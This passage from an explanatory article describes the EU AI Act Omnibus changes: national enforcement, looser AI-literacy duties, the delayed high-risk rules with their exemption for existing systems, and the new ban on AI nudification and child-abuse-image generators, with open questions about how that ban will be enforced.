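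National authorities will supervise most deployers, much as US states enforce pesticide labels, though the Commission's AI Office will handle some cases where the same corporate group developed the model, built the system and uses it. The retailer would therefore answer to a regulator in its own country, and the likelihood of a fine could vary between countries as it did between Florida and New Jersey.

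After complaining about the cost of complying, businesses won a looser training requirement as well as the delay. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", which lawmakers accepted was a burden, especially for smaller firms. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

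According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament who helped lead the negotiations, defended the longer timelines as a way of "establishing legal certainty" while keeping the Act's structure. The delay is fair to companies that could not prepare without standards, but job applicants and employees will wait 16 more months for the protections.

The rules do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless a system's design later changes significantly. If a provider sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. As written, the exemption also covers deployers, so employers who buy the tool will not have to follow its instructions. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.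 The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone, though few AI companies could sell an unchanged product for long.

### A direct ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. EU law had previously dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules, according to Euronews (2026). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for ignoring a provider's instructions.

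Whether a provider breaks the ban depends on what the system is for and how easily people can misuse it. An app sold for undressing people in photos is illegal unless it has a reliable way to establish their consent. A general image editor is also illegal if it predictably produces such pictures on request and lacks adequate safeguards. If the editor has good filters and someone bypasses them by substantially rewriting the software, the provider has probably not broken the ban, but it must take reasonable steps to correct misuse it learns about.

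The law's list of possible safeguards includes "usage restrictions" as well as filters, abuse detection and training a model to refuse. But the safeguards must reliably prevent the images, and a written rule can hardly do that alone. A company that forbids such images in its usage policy therefore has to enforce the rule in the EU, whereas in the United States it can mostly decide how strictly to enforce it.

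This rule is easier to automate than a ban on scams. A filter can recognize a realistic nude image without inferring the user's purpose, though it cannot detect whether the person shown consented.

The ban also applies to free and open-source systems, which the Act otherwise largely exempts. When people bypass a downloadable model's safeguards, the developer only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model.

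Organizations and professionals break the ban if they use AI to make such images. It probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo, because the exemption for personal use applies here too, though he may be committing a crime under national law. The ban mainly affects the companies that supply the tools, an approach McNamara described as "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

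The campaign group AlgorithmWatch wants to go further and ban AI that people can use to make sexual deepfakes, including general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. In *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, it also complains that European and national rules are poorly coordinated and leave gaps. Its broader ban would be simpler to enforce, but it could take lawful editing tools off the market.

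National authorities are the main enforcers of the ban, but in June one national communications regulator said the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).
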